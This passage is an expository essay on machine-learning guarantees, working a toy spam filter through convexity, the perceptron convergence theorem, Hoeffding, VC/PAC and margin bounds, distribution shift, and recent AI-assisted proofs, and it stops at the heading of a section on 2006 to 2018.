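# What machine learning lost when it moved from convergence proofs to empirical scaling

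## What a guarantee in machine learning says

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Starting in the late 1950s, researchers proved that certain training procedures would arrive at the best solution available to them, and that a program that did well on its examples would very probably do about as well on new ones from the same source. Until about 2010, the leading methods came with proofs of both kinds. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, then overtook those methods without comparable proofs. Its practitioners came to rely on tests with data held back from training and on curves fitted to how error falls as models grow.

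In the university lecture *Science of Deep Learning*, Khodak (2025) uses the support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s, to illustrate the older standard. It has a bound on its error on new data, and its training is an optimisation problem that mathematicians understand well. Khodak asks, "Can we hope to get the same for deep learning?" A very small program is the easiest place to see what "the same" would mean.

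### A filter with two parameters

The simplest spam filter stores every message a user has marked as spam and discards any new message that matches one of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this example in *Understanding Machine Learning* to show that memorisation alone gives the filter no way to label unseen messages. To catch new spam, it has to generalise, for instance by picking out words that tend to occur in spam.

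A slightly better filter counts suspicious words such as "won", "prize" and "free". Write *x* for the count. The filter computes

$$\text{score} = w x + b$$

and labels the message as spam if the score is above zero. The numbers *w* and *b* are its parameters, and the formula with the parameters left open is the model. Every choice of *w* and *b* gives one particular filter. All these filters together make up the hypothesis class, the set of all functions that the learning method could output.

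Training means choosing the parameters by means of labelled examples. Take two of them. "You won a prize" has *x* = 2 and is spam, so its target score is +1. "Lunch at one?" has *x* = 0 and is harmless, so its target is −1. A loss function turns each miss into a number, here the squared distance between score and target. The training loss is the average over the training examples:

$$L(w,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(2w + b - 1)^2 + (b + 1)^2\right]$$

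With both parameters at zero, each message misses its target by 1 and the training loss is 1.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves the parameter downhill by the slope times a step size that the programmer picks. At the starting point the slope is −2 in *w* and 0 in *b*. With a step size of 0.1, *w* moves to 0.2, *b* doesn't change, and the loss drops from 1 to 0.68. After many more steps the parameters settle near *w* = 1 and *b* = −1, the values at which the outputs for both messages match their targets exactly.

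The descent cannot get stuck partway, because this loss is convex. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points, which means every local minimum is a global one. Plotted over *w* and *b*, the loss is shaped like a bowl.

Still, a perfect score on two messages is poor evidence about the next thousand. The user cares about the test error, which is the expected error on new examples from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute it exactly, because it is an average over messages that nobody has written yet. Practitioners estimate it on test data, which are labelled messages kept out of training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. For the filter that only memorises, training error is zero, so the gap equals the share of incoming mail that is spam with new wording.

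A neural network repeats the little formula many times. It computes many weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple bend to each (a common choice replaces negative values with zero), and feeds the results into another layer of weighted sums. The bends let the network express rules that no single weighted sum can, such as treating "free" as suspicious unless the sender is a known contact. But with stacked layers, the loss as a function of all the weights together is no longer bowl-shaped. It has plateaus and passes, and it may have valleys of different depths.

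A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is low when it gives the actual next token a high probability. The training step is essentially the one above, but at a much larger scale. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite hundreds of billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens. A language model can also sort messages. Salman and Basta (2025), in *SpaLLM-Guard*, gave several language models a text message and instructed them to answer "Spam" or "Ham", the field's term for legitimate mail.

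### Three sources of error

Suppose a trained filter mislabels 6% of new messages. Perhaps 2% is beyond anyone's power, since the same words can be spam from one sender and welcome from another. The other four points are the excess error, and they can have quite different causes. Statisticians had long split the excess in two. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third part for the computer's failure to finish the job. In symbols, with *E* for test error,

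$$E(\tilde f) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f_{\mathcal F}) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(\hat f) - E(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{statistical}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f) - E(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Here $f^*$ is the best possible rule of any kind, $f_{\mathcal F}$ is the best rule in the hypothesis class, $\hat f$ is the member of the class with the lowest training loss, and $\tilde f$ is the function that training returned. The middle terms cancel, so the split is exact. Suppose the best possible spam filter errs on 2% of new messages, the best word-counting filter on 3%, the word-counting filter with the lowest training loss on 5%, and the one that training returned on 6%. The three parts are then one point, two points and one point.

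Approximation error comes from what the model class cannot express. The word counter treats "free" the same way in "free prize" and "are you free tonight", and more data will not change that. Approximation theory bounds this error by proving that some setting of the weights comes within a stated distance of the target. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, begins with the classical universal approximation theorems, which show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. The theorems do not specify how large the network must be, and they prove only that good weights exist, not that training will find them.

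Statistical error comes from having only finite data. If "Thursday" happened to appear only in spam among 200 training messages, a filter with a separate weight for every word would count it as evidence of spam. More data make such coincidences rarer, while a larger hypothesis class leaves more room for them. Generalisation bounds address this error by proving upper limits on the test error, or on the generalisation gap, that hold with high probability. Most of the classical ones rely on uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for every function in the hypothesis class at once. Showing this for one function fixed in advance would not be enough, because training uses the data to select its function and favours functions whose training error is low by luck.

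Optimisation error is the gap between the training loss the optimiser reaches and the lowest possible training loss. The corresponding proof, called a convergence guarantee, shows that the optimiser reaches a stated kind of solution, usually within a stated number of steps. For the two-parameter filter, the standard result for convex functions, which Khodak's lecture includes, puts the training loss after *T* steps within 10/*T* of its minimum, so a thousand steps bring it within 0.01. For a loss that is not convex, the usual guarantee is much weaker. It shows only that the optimiser reaches a stationary point, where every slope is zero, which may be a plateau or a saddle point well above the minimum. As Jiao and colleagues point out, reaching a stationary point does not by itself limit the distance to the best solution.

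Reducing one part of the error can also increase another. Bottou and Bousquet compared several optimisers on convex problems with plenty of data and limited computing time. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example for each step, was among the worst at reducing the training loss. On large problems it still gave the best test error, because it could process more examples in the time allowed. An optimiser with a better convergence guarantee therefore does not necessarily produce a better filter, and a proof about one part of the error does not bound the total.

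Proofs that bound all three parts together exist for rather special networks. Jiao and colleagues compare three approaches. Two set the optimisation error to zero and study the function with the lowest training loss, without addressing how to find it. The third analyses a real training algorithm on an architecture built from many small networks side by side.

### Where the examples come from

The classical statistical proofs assume that examples are i.i.d., meaning that they all come independently from one fixed distribution. A distribution specifies how likely each possible message is. Distribution shift is a difference between the data people used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Spammers create this difference deliberately. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the spammer who tries to mislead the filter's designer as an example of an adversarial source of data.

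Salman and Basta measured how shift affects a spam filter. They trained a support vector machine on an old public collection of text messages and tested it on a held-out fifth, where it caught 98.0% of the spam. On spam that people reported between 2020 and 2023, it caught 7.2%. It let nearly everything through, and false alarms stayed at 0.3% or below throughout. A language model that they tuned on the same collection caught 81.1% of the recent spam, and 92.8% when its instructions included five recent examples.

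The 98.0% was a sound estimate for messages like those in the collection. It did not apply to spam from a decade later, and a tighter bound under the i.i.d. assumption would not have helped. The collection itself may partly explain the size of the drop. *SpamDam* (2024) reports that it dates from 2012 and contains only hundreds of spam messages, yet almost every study of the subject had used it.

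Spam filtering provides similar but weaker evidence. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, cite detectors that catch more than 99% of spam in controlled tests, but the filtering apps, commercial services and public models they tested themselves all missed more than 5%. These were different filters, so the figures do not isolate the effect of shift, but they show how much laboratory results can differ from what phone owners get.

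### Guarantees, predictions and regularities

Statements about trained models differ in kind as well as in strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, carefully separates theorems from empirical laws. To see what the field lost, it helps to distinguish worst-case guarantees, average-case predictions and empirical regularities.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every case that meets its assumptions. Suppose a finished filter is tested on 1,000 fresh labelled messages. By Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages, the error rate on those messages lies within 4.3 percentage points of the true test error with probability at least 95%. This holds for any filter and any distribution of messages, provided the 1,000 are i.i.d. and nobody used them to build the filter. "Worst case" refers to the distribution, and the remaining 5% allows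 for an unlucky sample. If the assumptions fail, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. Guarantees this general are often loose, because a bound on test error that has to cover every distribution can be far above the error of a particular filter. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it excludes no possible error rate, as with a bound of 300%.

An average-case prediction uses a description of typical data to calculate the error to expect. A theorist might assume that word counts follow a bell curve and calculate the average test error of a mail filter trained on 500 examples. The calculation can be rigorous under that assumption but still only approximate the error on real mail, which may be higher or lower, so experiments have to check it. Simon and colleagues consider this type of work the most promising for deep networks, and describe it as favouring "accurate average-case predictions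 over rigorous worst-case bounds".

An empirical regularity is a pattern in measurements that need not be derived from theory. Suppose the filter errs on 8% of test messages after training on 1,000 examples, on 6% after 2,000 and on 4.5% after 4,000. Each doubling removes a quarter of the error, so an engineer could reasonably expect about 3.4% after 8,000, but no theorem guarantees that the error will keep falling at this rate. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of data or the computation used, began as such regularities. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) lists them among the quantitative observations that would be worth explaining with a theory.

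For many purposes, a good empirical regularity is more useful than a vacuous guarantee. An engineer deciding how much data to buy needs an estimate close to the true value. Someone arguing that a system is safe needs more than a low average error, because the average doesn't show where the errors fall. A filter with a test error of 1% may fail on every message of one rare kind, and an attacker who discovers this can send only messages of that kind. Zhao treats robustness and distribution shift as questions beyond approximation, optimisation and generalisation, and even a perfect theory of those three would not answer them.

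The phrase "lost guarantees" groups together three kinds of guarantee in machine learning. Some proofs covered widely used methods and lost their relevance when practitioners moved to other methods. Others never covered deep networks, which are nonconvex and often overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly. Still others are sound but never covered what safety needs, because they limit average error on data from an unchanging source. The question is which of the old guarantees belong in each group, and whether any later theory can replace them.

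## The guarantees of 1958 to 2005

The earliest guarantee in machine learning covered the perceptron, a device with a single layer of adjustable weights. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, proposed it in 1957 and published an account the next year. He meant it as a contribution to brain science, and his 1961 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, is subtitled *Perceptrons and the Theory of Brain Mechanisms*. Without the biology, a perceptron is the word-counting spam filter with a different rule for setting the weights.

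### The perceptron theorem

Describe each message by a list of numbers $x$, here the count of suspicious words followed by a constant 1, so that the offset *b* becomes a weight like any other. The label $y$ is +1 for spam and −1 for harmless mail. The score $w\cdot x$ is the sum of each number times its weight. The perceptron takes the messages one at a time and leaves the weights alone if the score has the right sign. If the sign is wrong, or the score is exactly zero, it makes a correction:

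$$w \leftarrow w + y\,x$$

It adds a missed spam message to the weights and subtracts a harmless message that it got wrong. If both weights start at zero, it needs three corrections for the two messages used earlier.

| Pass | Message | Score | Correction | Weights (*w*, *b*) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You won a prize" | 0 | add (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 1 | "Lunch at one?" | 1 | subtract (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
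| 2 | "You won a prize" | 4 | none | (2, 0) |
| 2 | "Lunch at one?" | 0 | subtract (0, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | "You won a prize" | 3 | none | (2, −1) |
| 3 | "Lunch at one?" | −1 | none | (2, −1) |

A third message, "Are you free tonight?", now goes between them. It is harmless but has one suspicious word. Starting again from zero, the perceptron needs eleven corrections before it classifies all three messages correctly. It ends at *w* = 2 and *b* = −3, so it labels as spam any message with two or more suspicious words.

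The new message makes the task harder because it lies close to the spam. To measure the difficulty, treat each list $x$ as a point, and let $R$ be the distance from the origin to the farthest point. Suppose some weight vector $u$ of length 1 classifies every message correctly, with $y(u\cdot x)\ge\gamma>0$ for all of them. The margin $\gamma$ is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest message. The perceptron convergence theorem limits the number of corrections to $(R/\gamma)^2$, regardless of the messages' order or how often they repeat.

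The proof follows the weights after *k* corrections, $w_k$, from the start at $w_0=0$. Each correction adds $yx$, and $u\cdot(yx)$ is at least γ, so the part of the weight vector that points along $u$ grows by at least γ every time. After *k* corrections $u\cdot w_k\ge k\gamma$. The total length grows more slowly. Corrections happen only on mistakes, where $y(w_{k-1}\cdot x)\le 0$, and so

$$|w_k|^2 = |w_{k-1}|^2 + 2y(w_{k-1}\cdot x) + |x|^2 \le |w_{k-1}|^2 + R^2$$

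Adding this up gives $|w_k|^2\le kR^2$. No vector has a component longer than itself, which means that $k\gamma\le\sqrt{k}\,R$, and dividing by $\sqrt{k}\,\gamma$ and squaring leaves

$$k\le (R/\gamma)^2$$

For the two messages, $R^2=5$ and the largest possible margin has $\gamma^2=1/2$, so the limit is 10 corrections. Training took 3. Adding the third message lowers $\gamma^2$ to 1/13 and raises the limit to 65, and training took 11. The formula doesn't include the number of messages or features, so a million messages with ten thousand word counts each would have the same limit if $R/\gamma$ were the same.

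Novikoff (1963) gave essentially this argument in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, after presenting it in a talk in April 1962. He allowed any starting weights and a positive threshold; setting both to zero gives the formula $(R/\gamma)^2$. He wrote that the theorem was by then one of the most often re-proved in the field, and that early versions had been unclear enough to make people doubt it. The course notes *The Perceptron Convergence Theorem* credit Agmon, and Motzkin and Schoenberg, with discovering it independently in 1954 in work on systems of linear inequalities. But Novikoff, who heard of Agmon's paper only after finishing his own, considered the procedures similar, not identical.

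The theorem's one demanding condition is that a perfect separator must exist. A single spam message with the same word counts as a harmless one is enough to keep the weights changing forever. The proof doesn't use probability, so the limit on mistakes would hold even if a spammer chose each message after inspecting the current weights, as long as one fixed filter could classify every message correctly with margin γ. Later generalisation bounds relied on probabilistic assumptions.

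### How fast convex problems converge

Proofs in convex optimisation don't assume that a perfect separator exists. They compare the loss reached in training, $f(w_t)$, with the lowest possible loss, $f(w^*)$, whatever its value. Here $f$ is the training loss, $w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, and $w^*$ is a set of weights that minimises $f$. Gradient descent repeats the step $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla f(w_t)$, where $\nabla f$ is the list of slopes and $\eta$ is the step size.

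A slope is accurate only at the point where the computer calculates it, so the proof needs a limit on how quickly slopes change. A function is *L*-smooth if, between any two points, the slopes differ by at most *L* times the distance. For a convex, *L*-smooth loss and a step size of 1/*L*, the standard result is

$$f(w_T)-f(w^*)\le\frac{LD^2}{2T}$$

where *T* is the number of steps and *D* the distance from the starting weights to $w^*$. In the two-parameter filter *L* is about 5.24 and $D^2$ is 2, so the loss after *T* steps is within 5.24/*T* of its minimum. The figure of 10/*T* given earlier was for the more cautious step size of 0.1. In MIT's *Statistical Learning Theory and Applications*, a graduate course, the lecturers reduce the classical conditions to two, a convex function and a small step size, and add that neural networks break both.

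Stochastic gradient descent replaces the full slope with $g_t$, the slope for one random example, which is right only on average. The analysis follows the squared distance to the minimiser, much as the perceptron proof follows the squared length of the weights:

$$|w_{t+1}-w^*|^2=|w_t-w^*|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(w_t-w^*)+\eta^2|g_t|^2$$

On average over the random choice, $g_t$ equals the true slope, and convexity makes the middle product at least $f(w_t)-f(w^*)$. Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the average squared length of $g_t$. Sum the equation over *T* steps, use the fact that a squared distance cannot fall below zero, and divide by $2\eta T$. The average excess loss over the run is then at most $D^2/(2\eta T)+\eta G^2/2$. A large step size inflates the noise term and a small one leaves too much distance to cover. The best compromise, $\eta=D/(G\sqrt T)$, gives

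$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\bar w)-f(w^*)\right]\le\frac{GD}{\sqrt T}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the weights over the run and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the random choices of example.

To make the bound ten times smaller, gradient descent needs ten times as many steps and the stochastic version needs a hundred times as many, though each stochastic step takes far less computation when there are many examples. In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov found a method whose error shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$, so it needs only about three times as many steps. All three rates hold for every convex function that meets the stated conditions, and a user can work out in advance how long to run the computer.

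### From one fixed filter to a whole class

The rates concern the training loss. To get from there to errors on new messages, we first consider a filter chosen before the data are drawn. Let *p* be its true error rate and $\hat p$ the share of *n* i.i.d. messages it gets wrong. Then $\hat p$ is the average of the $X_i$, where $X_i$ is 1 if the filter gets message *i* wrong and 0 otherwise. We want to know how likely $\hat p$ is to differ from *p* by ε or more.

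Wassily Hoeffding's argument of 1963 magnifies large deviations by putting them in an exponent. For any positive number *s*, Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, gives

$$P(\hat p-p\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-sn\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{s\sum_i (X_i-p)}\right]$$

Because the messages are independent, the average on the right splits into *n* separate factors. For a quantity between 0 and 1, each factor is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. The whole right side is then at most $e^{n(s^2/8-s\varepsilon)}$, which is smallest at $s=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Deviations in the other direction have the same limit, and together

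$$P(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

On 100,000 messages, with 95% confidence, this puts the observed error rate within 0.43 percentage points of the true one.

A filter chosen by training needs uniform convergence instead, a statement about every filter at once. Let *H* be a hypothesis class with a finite number |*H*| of functions. The probability that at least one of them has a misleading training error is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk of failure δ and solving for ε gives the basic generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a generalisation gap of at most

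$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound covers every function in the class, including whichever one training selects. It depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it can be small even for very large classes. With $2^{1000}$ functions, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the logarithm of the class size is about 693, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.7, and the bound is $\sqrt{696.8/200{,}000}$, or about 0.06. If a filter errs on 3% of its training messages, it will therefore err on at most 9% of new ones, with at least 95% probability over the choice of training sample.

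A file of 1,000 bits can describe any one of $2^{1000}$ functions, and 31 weights of 32 bits each take up about that much space. The bound is therefore small only when the model has few bits relative to the number of examples. For a network with a million such weights, the same formula gives a vacuous bound of 1,050%.

The bound is much tighter if the filter makes no training errors. A filter with a true error rate above ε gets all *n* examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. A union bound over the class then limits the true error rate to $(\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta))/n$. With the same numbers, this is 0.7% instead of 6%, because the bound no longer has a square root.

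### VC dimension and PAC learning

In mathematics a weight can be any real number, so even the two-parameter filter belongs to an infinite class and ln|*H*| has no finite value. But on a given set of messages, most of those filters produce the same labels as other filters in the class. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of different labellings they can produce.

Work on perceptrons had already raised the question. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, studied which labellings of the corners of a cube a single linear threshold unit can produce. In two dimensions, the cube is a square, and a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings of its corners. The other two give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

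In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, in Moscow, turned such counts into a general theory. A class of functions shatters a set of points if its functions can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. A filter on a single word count can shatter two messages with different counts. It cannot shatter three, because it cannot label the lowest and highest counts as spam and the middle one as harmless, so its VC dimension is 2. For linear filters with *m* features and an offset, the VC dimension is *m* + 1. The VC dimension doesn't always match the number of parameters. The class of rules that label *x* by the sign of sin(*ax*) has one parameter, *a*, and an infinite VC dimension.

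Once the number of examples exceeds the VC dimension *d*, the number of possible labellings grows much more slowly. On *n* points a class can produce at most $(en/d)^d$ labellings, a polynomial in *n*, out of the $2^n$ that exist. Vapnik and Chervonenkis put this to use by imagining a second sample as large as the first. If some function had a training error far from its test error, its error rates on the two samples would usually differ as well. That comparison involves only 2*n* points, on which even an infinite class has finitely many labellings, and for each labelling the chance of a large difference is small because a message is as likely to land in one sample as in the other. A union over labellings replaces the union over functions, and the gap for every function in the class is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

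$$\sqrt{\frac{8\left(d\ln(2en/d)+\ln(4/\delta)\right)}{n}}$$

A linear filter on ten word counts has *d* = 11. With 100,000 messages and δ = 0.05, its gap is at most 0.10. For a filter on an ordinary vocabulary of 10,000 words, *d* = 10,001 and the bound is 1.79. That bound is vacuous because the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1, so the problem of vacuous bounds predates deep learning.

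Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, approached learning as a computational problem. His 1984 paper *A Theory of the Learnable* led to the definition called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". In the usual form of this definition, a class of functions is PAC learnable if some algorithm, for any distribution of examples and any target function in the class, returns a function with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution. Efficient PAC learning also requires the running time to be polynomial.

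Valiant's own model was somewhat different. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) describes a learner that receives only positive examples but can query whether a case of its choosing belongs to the target. Even so, the paper proves that the number of examples and queries must be at least about a ninth of the VC dimension.

For the usual form, the VC dimension completely answers the statistical half of the question. A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits this theorem to Vapnik and Chervonenkis and to two groups of American researchers who published in 1989. If some function in the class makes no errors, the learner needs on the order of $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor; otherwise, $\varepsilon^2$ replaces $\varepsilon$. PAC learning requires success on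 every distribution, so no algorithm can guarantee it for a class with infinite VC dimension, but such a class may still be easy to learn on the distributions that occur in practice.

### Margins and the support vector machine

The vocabulary filter works well in practice despite its bound of 179%, and the perceptron theorem suggests a possible reason. The theorem's mistake bound depends only on *R*/γ, not on the number of features. In the 1990s researchers proved generalisation bounds with the same property.

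Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, is a convenient way to derive them. It is computed by giving each training message a random label of +1 or −1, finding the function in the class whose outputs best match those labels, and averaging the quality of the match over all the random labelings. For linear filters whose weight vector has length at most *B*, the best match comes from pointing the weights along the sum of the randomly signed messages. Most of the terms in that sum cancel, so its typical length is at most $R\sqrt n$ instead of *Rn*, and the complexity is at most $BR/\sqrt n$. The lecturers in the MIT course contrast this with the VC dimension, which is a worst case over all possible data. Rademacher complexity depends on the actual sample and is usually tighter.

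To use it, replace the count of errors by the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y(w\cdot x))$. It is zero only if a message is on the right side with a score of at least 1 in size, and it is never less than 1 for a message on the wrong side. The average hinge loss is therefore never below the error rate, and with probability at least 1 − δ

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training hinge loss}+\frac{2BR}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

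A filter with weight vector $w$ that gives every message a score of at least 1 in the right direction has a margin of at least 1/|*w*|. A shorter weight vector therefore guarantees a wider margin, and *BR* corresponds to *R*/γ. If *BR* = 10, the last two terms add up to 6.7 percentage points for 100,000 messages, regardless of vocabulary size.

The support vector machine is the method that this bound recommends. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik introduced it in 1992, and Corinna Cortes and Vapnik extended it in 1995 to data that no line separates. It chooses the weights that minimise

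$$\tfrac12|w|^2+C\sum_i\max\left(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i)\right)$$

where the constant *C* sets the price of violations relative to the length of the weights. For the three short messages and a large *C* the answer is *w* = 2 and *b* = −3. The perceptron reached the same weights, but by luck, since its rule stops at any separator and takes no account of the margin.

Both terms of the objective are convex, so the convergence guarantees apply. Finding the linear filter with the fewest training errors is NP-hard if no perfect separator exists, which means no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every data set unless P = NP. The support vector machine avoids this problem by replacing the error rate with the hinge loss, which is convex and never below the error rate.

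The two proofs give bounds of almost the same form. If the length of the weights is limited directly to *B*, which is an equivalent way to set up the problem, and stochastic gradient descent starts from zero, then the distance *D* to the best weights is at most *B*. The slope of the hinge loss is never longer than *R*, so the rate $GD/\sqrt T$ becomes $BR/\sqrt T$. The statistical term was $2BR/\sqrt n$. With *BR* = 10 and one step for each of 100,000 examples, the optimisation error is at most 3.2 points on average, and a hundred times as many steps reduce the bound to 0.3. A user who knew *B*, *R* and *n* could bound the error from stopping early and the error from limited data, for an algorithm that ran on an ordinary computer. The practical methods used faster special-purpose solvers with the same kind of guarantee.

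Neither proof limits the lowest attainable hinge loss, which is large if spam and harmless mail use the same words. Kernels addressed this. The trained filter can be written as a weighted sum of similarities between the new message and the training messages, and a kernel replaces the dot product as the measure of similarity. The kernel $(1+x\cdot x')^2$, for example, in effect gives a weight to every pair of words, so "free" can count differently with "tonight" than with "prize". 10,000 words form about 50 million pairs, but the computer never lists them. The problem remains convex, and the margin bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so both guarantees still hold.

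The engineer had to choose the kernel. The MIT lecturers point out that the number of parameters needed to approximate a general function grows exponentially with the number of variables. They add that kernel machines, unlike deep networks, cannot take advantage when a function is built from simpler functions of a few variables each. The approximation part of the error therefore had no comparable guarantee. The method was also hard to scale, since a general kernel on 100,000 examples requires about five billion pairwise similarities.

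Support vector machines are named after the training examples that lie at the edge of the margin. In the three-message example, these support vectors are "You won a prize" and "Are you free tonight?", and deleting "Lunch at one?" would leave the filter unchanged. This property leads to a different sort of bound. If *k* of the *n* training messages are enough to reconstruct the filter, the other *n* − *k* serve almost as fresh test data. A union bound over all possible choices of *k* messages corrects for having used the data to select them. By this reasoning, a support vector machine with 500 support vectors and no errors on 100,000 messages has a test error of at most 3.2% with 95% confidence. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Manfred Warmuth conjectured that for every class of VC dimension *d*, a number of examples proportional to *d* is always enough to reconstruct a function that fits the whole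 training set. The best bound that depended on *d* alone was exponential until *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Warmuth and colleagues, 2026) proved one of order $d^2\log^2 d$, which settles a weaker form of the conjecture.

### Limits known at the time

Few people used these bounds to predict an error rate. The MIT lecturers call generalisation bounds "quantitatively meaningless but qualitatively useful" because setting some data aside and measuring the error is easier and gives a better number, which was as true in the 1990s as it is now. Testing any filter on a thousand fresh messages gives its error rate to within 4.3 points, a tighter estimate than the margin bound gives from a hundred thousand. The bounds were more useful as guides to design, since they gave reasons to prefer wide margins and short weight vectors and showed which quantities determine how much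 data is needed.

Outside convex problems, training could be hard in the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network of three threshold units is NP-complete. Two of the units receive the inputs, the third combines their outputs, and the task is to decide whether any weights fit all the training examples. The perceptron theorem guarantees that training a single unit will find a perfect separator if one exists, but no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a perfect fit for the three-unit network whenever one exists, unless P = NP. So neural networks had no general convergence guarantee to lose. The theorem doesn't show that training is hard in typical cases, however, because its proof relies on training sets designed to be difficult. It also applies to a network of fixed size, while an engineer who can't fit the data can try a larger one.

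Hoeffding's proof uses the assumption of i.i.d. data in two places. Independence lets the average split into separate factors, and identical distribution makes *p* the error rate on future messages as well as on the sample. If the source changes, and the old and new sources differ by at most τ in the probability they give to any set of messages, the error rate can rise by as much as τ, and no number of old messages is enough to determine τ. The VC, PAC and margin bounds have the same restriction, which affected the support vector machine that Salman and Basta tested on newer spam.

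Vapnik and his colleagues stated the assumption at the start of their theorems. It was often close enough to the truth for recognising handwritten digits or sorting post. It is a much stronger assumption for a system that acts on its surroundings, because the system's behaviour changes the data it receives.

### AI systems as provers

Research on these guarantees continued after 2005, and AI systems now do part of it. So far, these systems have settled questions within the classical theory, about convex problems, linear programs and abstract hypothesis classes.

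One of the earliest guarantees concerns Nesterov's method of 1983, which adds momentum, so that each step continues part of the previous movement. Its loss approaches the minimum at the rate $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps, but for four decades nobody knew whether the weights always settle at one point. If the lowest points of the loss form a flat valley floor, the weights could drift along it forever while the loss approached its minimum. In *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, Jang and Ryu (2025) proved with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro that the weights do settle.

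The proof first models the method as a ball rolling with gradually fading friction. The path stays in a bounded region, so it keeps returning close to at least one minimiser. Suppose it kept returning to two, $z_1$ and $z_2$. For each of them, a known energy never increases along the path and therefore converges. Subtracting one energy from the other cancels the loss and speed terms, and the remainder forces the squared distance to $z_1$ minus the squared distance to $z_2$ to converge too. This difference is close to $-|z_1-z_2|^2$ near $z_1$ and $+|z_1-z_2|^2$ near $z_2$. Since it has only one limit, the two values must be equal, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the same point. The proof for the method's discrete steps follows the same plan.

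According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5 helped mathematician Ernest Ryu solve a 40-year-old open problem* (2025), Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent about twelve hours over three days on the problem. Jang and Ryu estimate that about 80% of the model's arguments were wrong, and their own part was to filter the arguments and recognise the promising ones. They had to withdraw an additional result, on a variant with weaker friction, because they had not checked the model's argument carefully enough.

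A year later, AI was solving bigger problems with less human help. Linear programming means optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The perceptron's task is a special case: finding weights with $y_i(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1$ for every message. The perceptron's limit of $(R/\gamma)^2$ corrections can be enormous when the margin is tiny. Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, from 1979, avoids that, but as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, its number of arithmetic operations still grows with the number of digits in the data. A strongly polynomial algorithm needs a number of operations that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still listed the existence of such an algorithm as an open question. OpenAI released an AI-generated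 solution on 24 November (the date is from Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). For separable data, the number of operations needed to find a perfect linear filter therefore need not depend on the margin.

OpenAI's release also included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The disproof rules out a polynomial worst-case running time for the textbook simplex method, which solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of the region the constraints allow. Huiberts expects little practical effect, partly because working simplex programs differ from the textbook version and partly because the counterexamples are so large. The number of dimensions in the smallest one has about $10^{19}$ digits.

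AI has also contributed to the theory of generalisation. The PAC theorem requires a technical condition on which sets have well-defined probabilities, and *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) presents a class of the lowest nontrivial VC dimension in which a learner can fit every example and still fail to be PAC. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the first drafts of the proofs.

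## How practice moved away from proofs, 2006 to 2018

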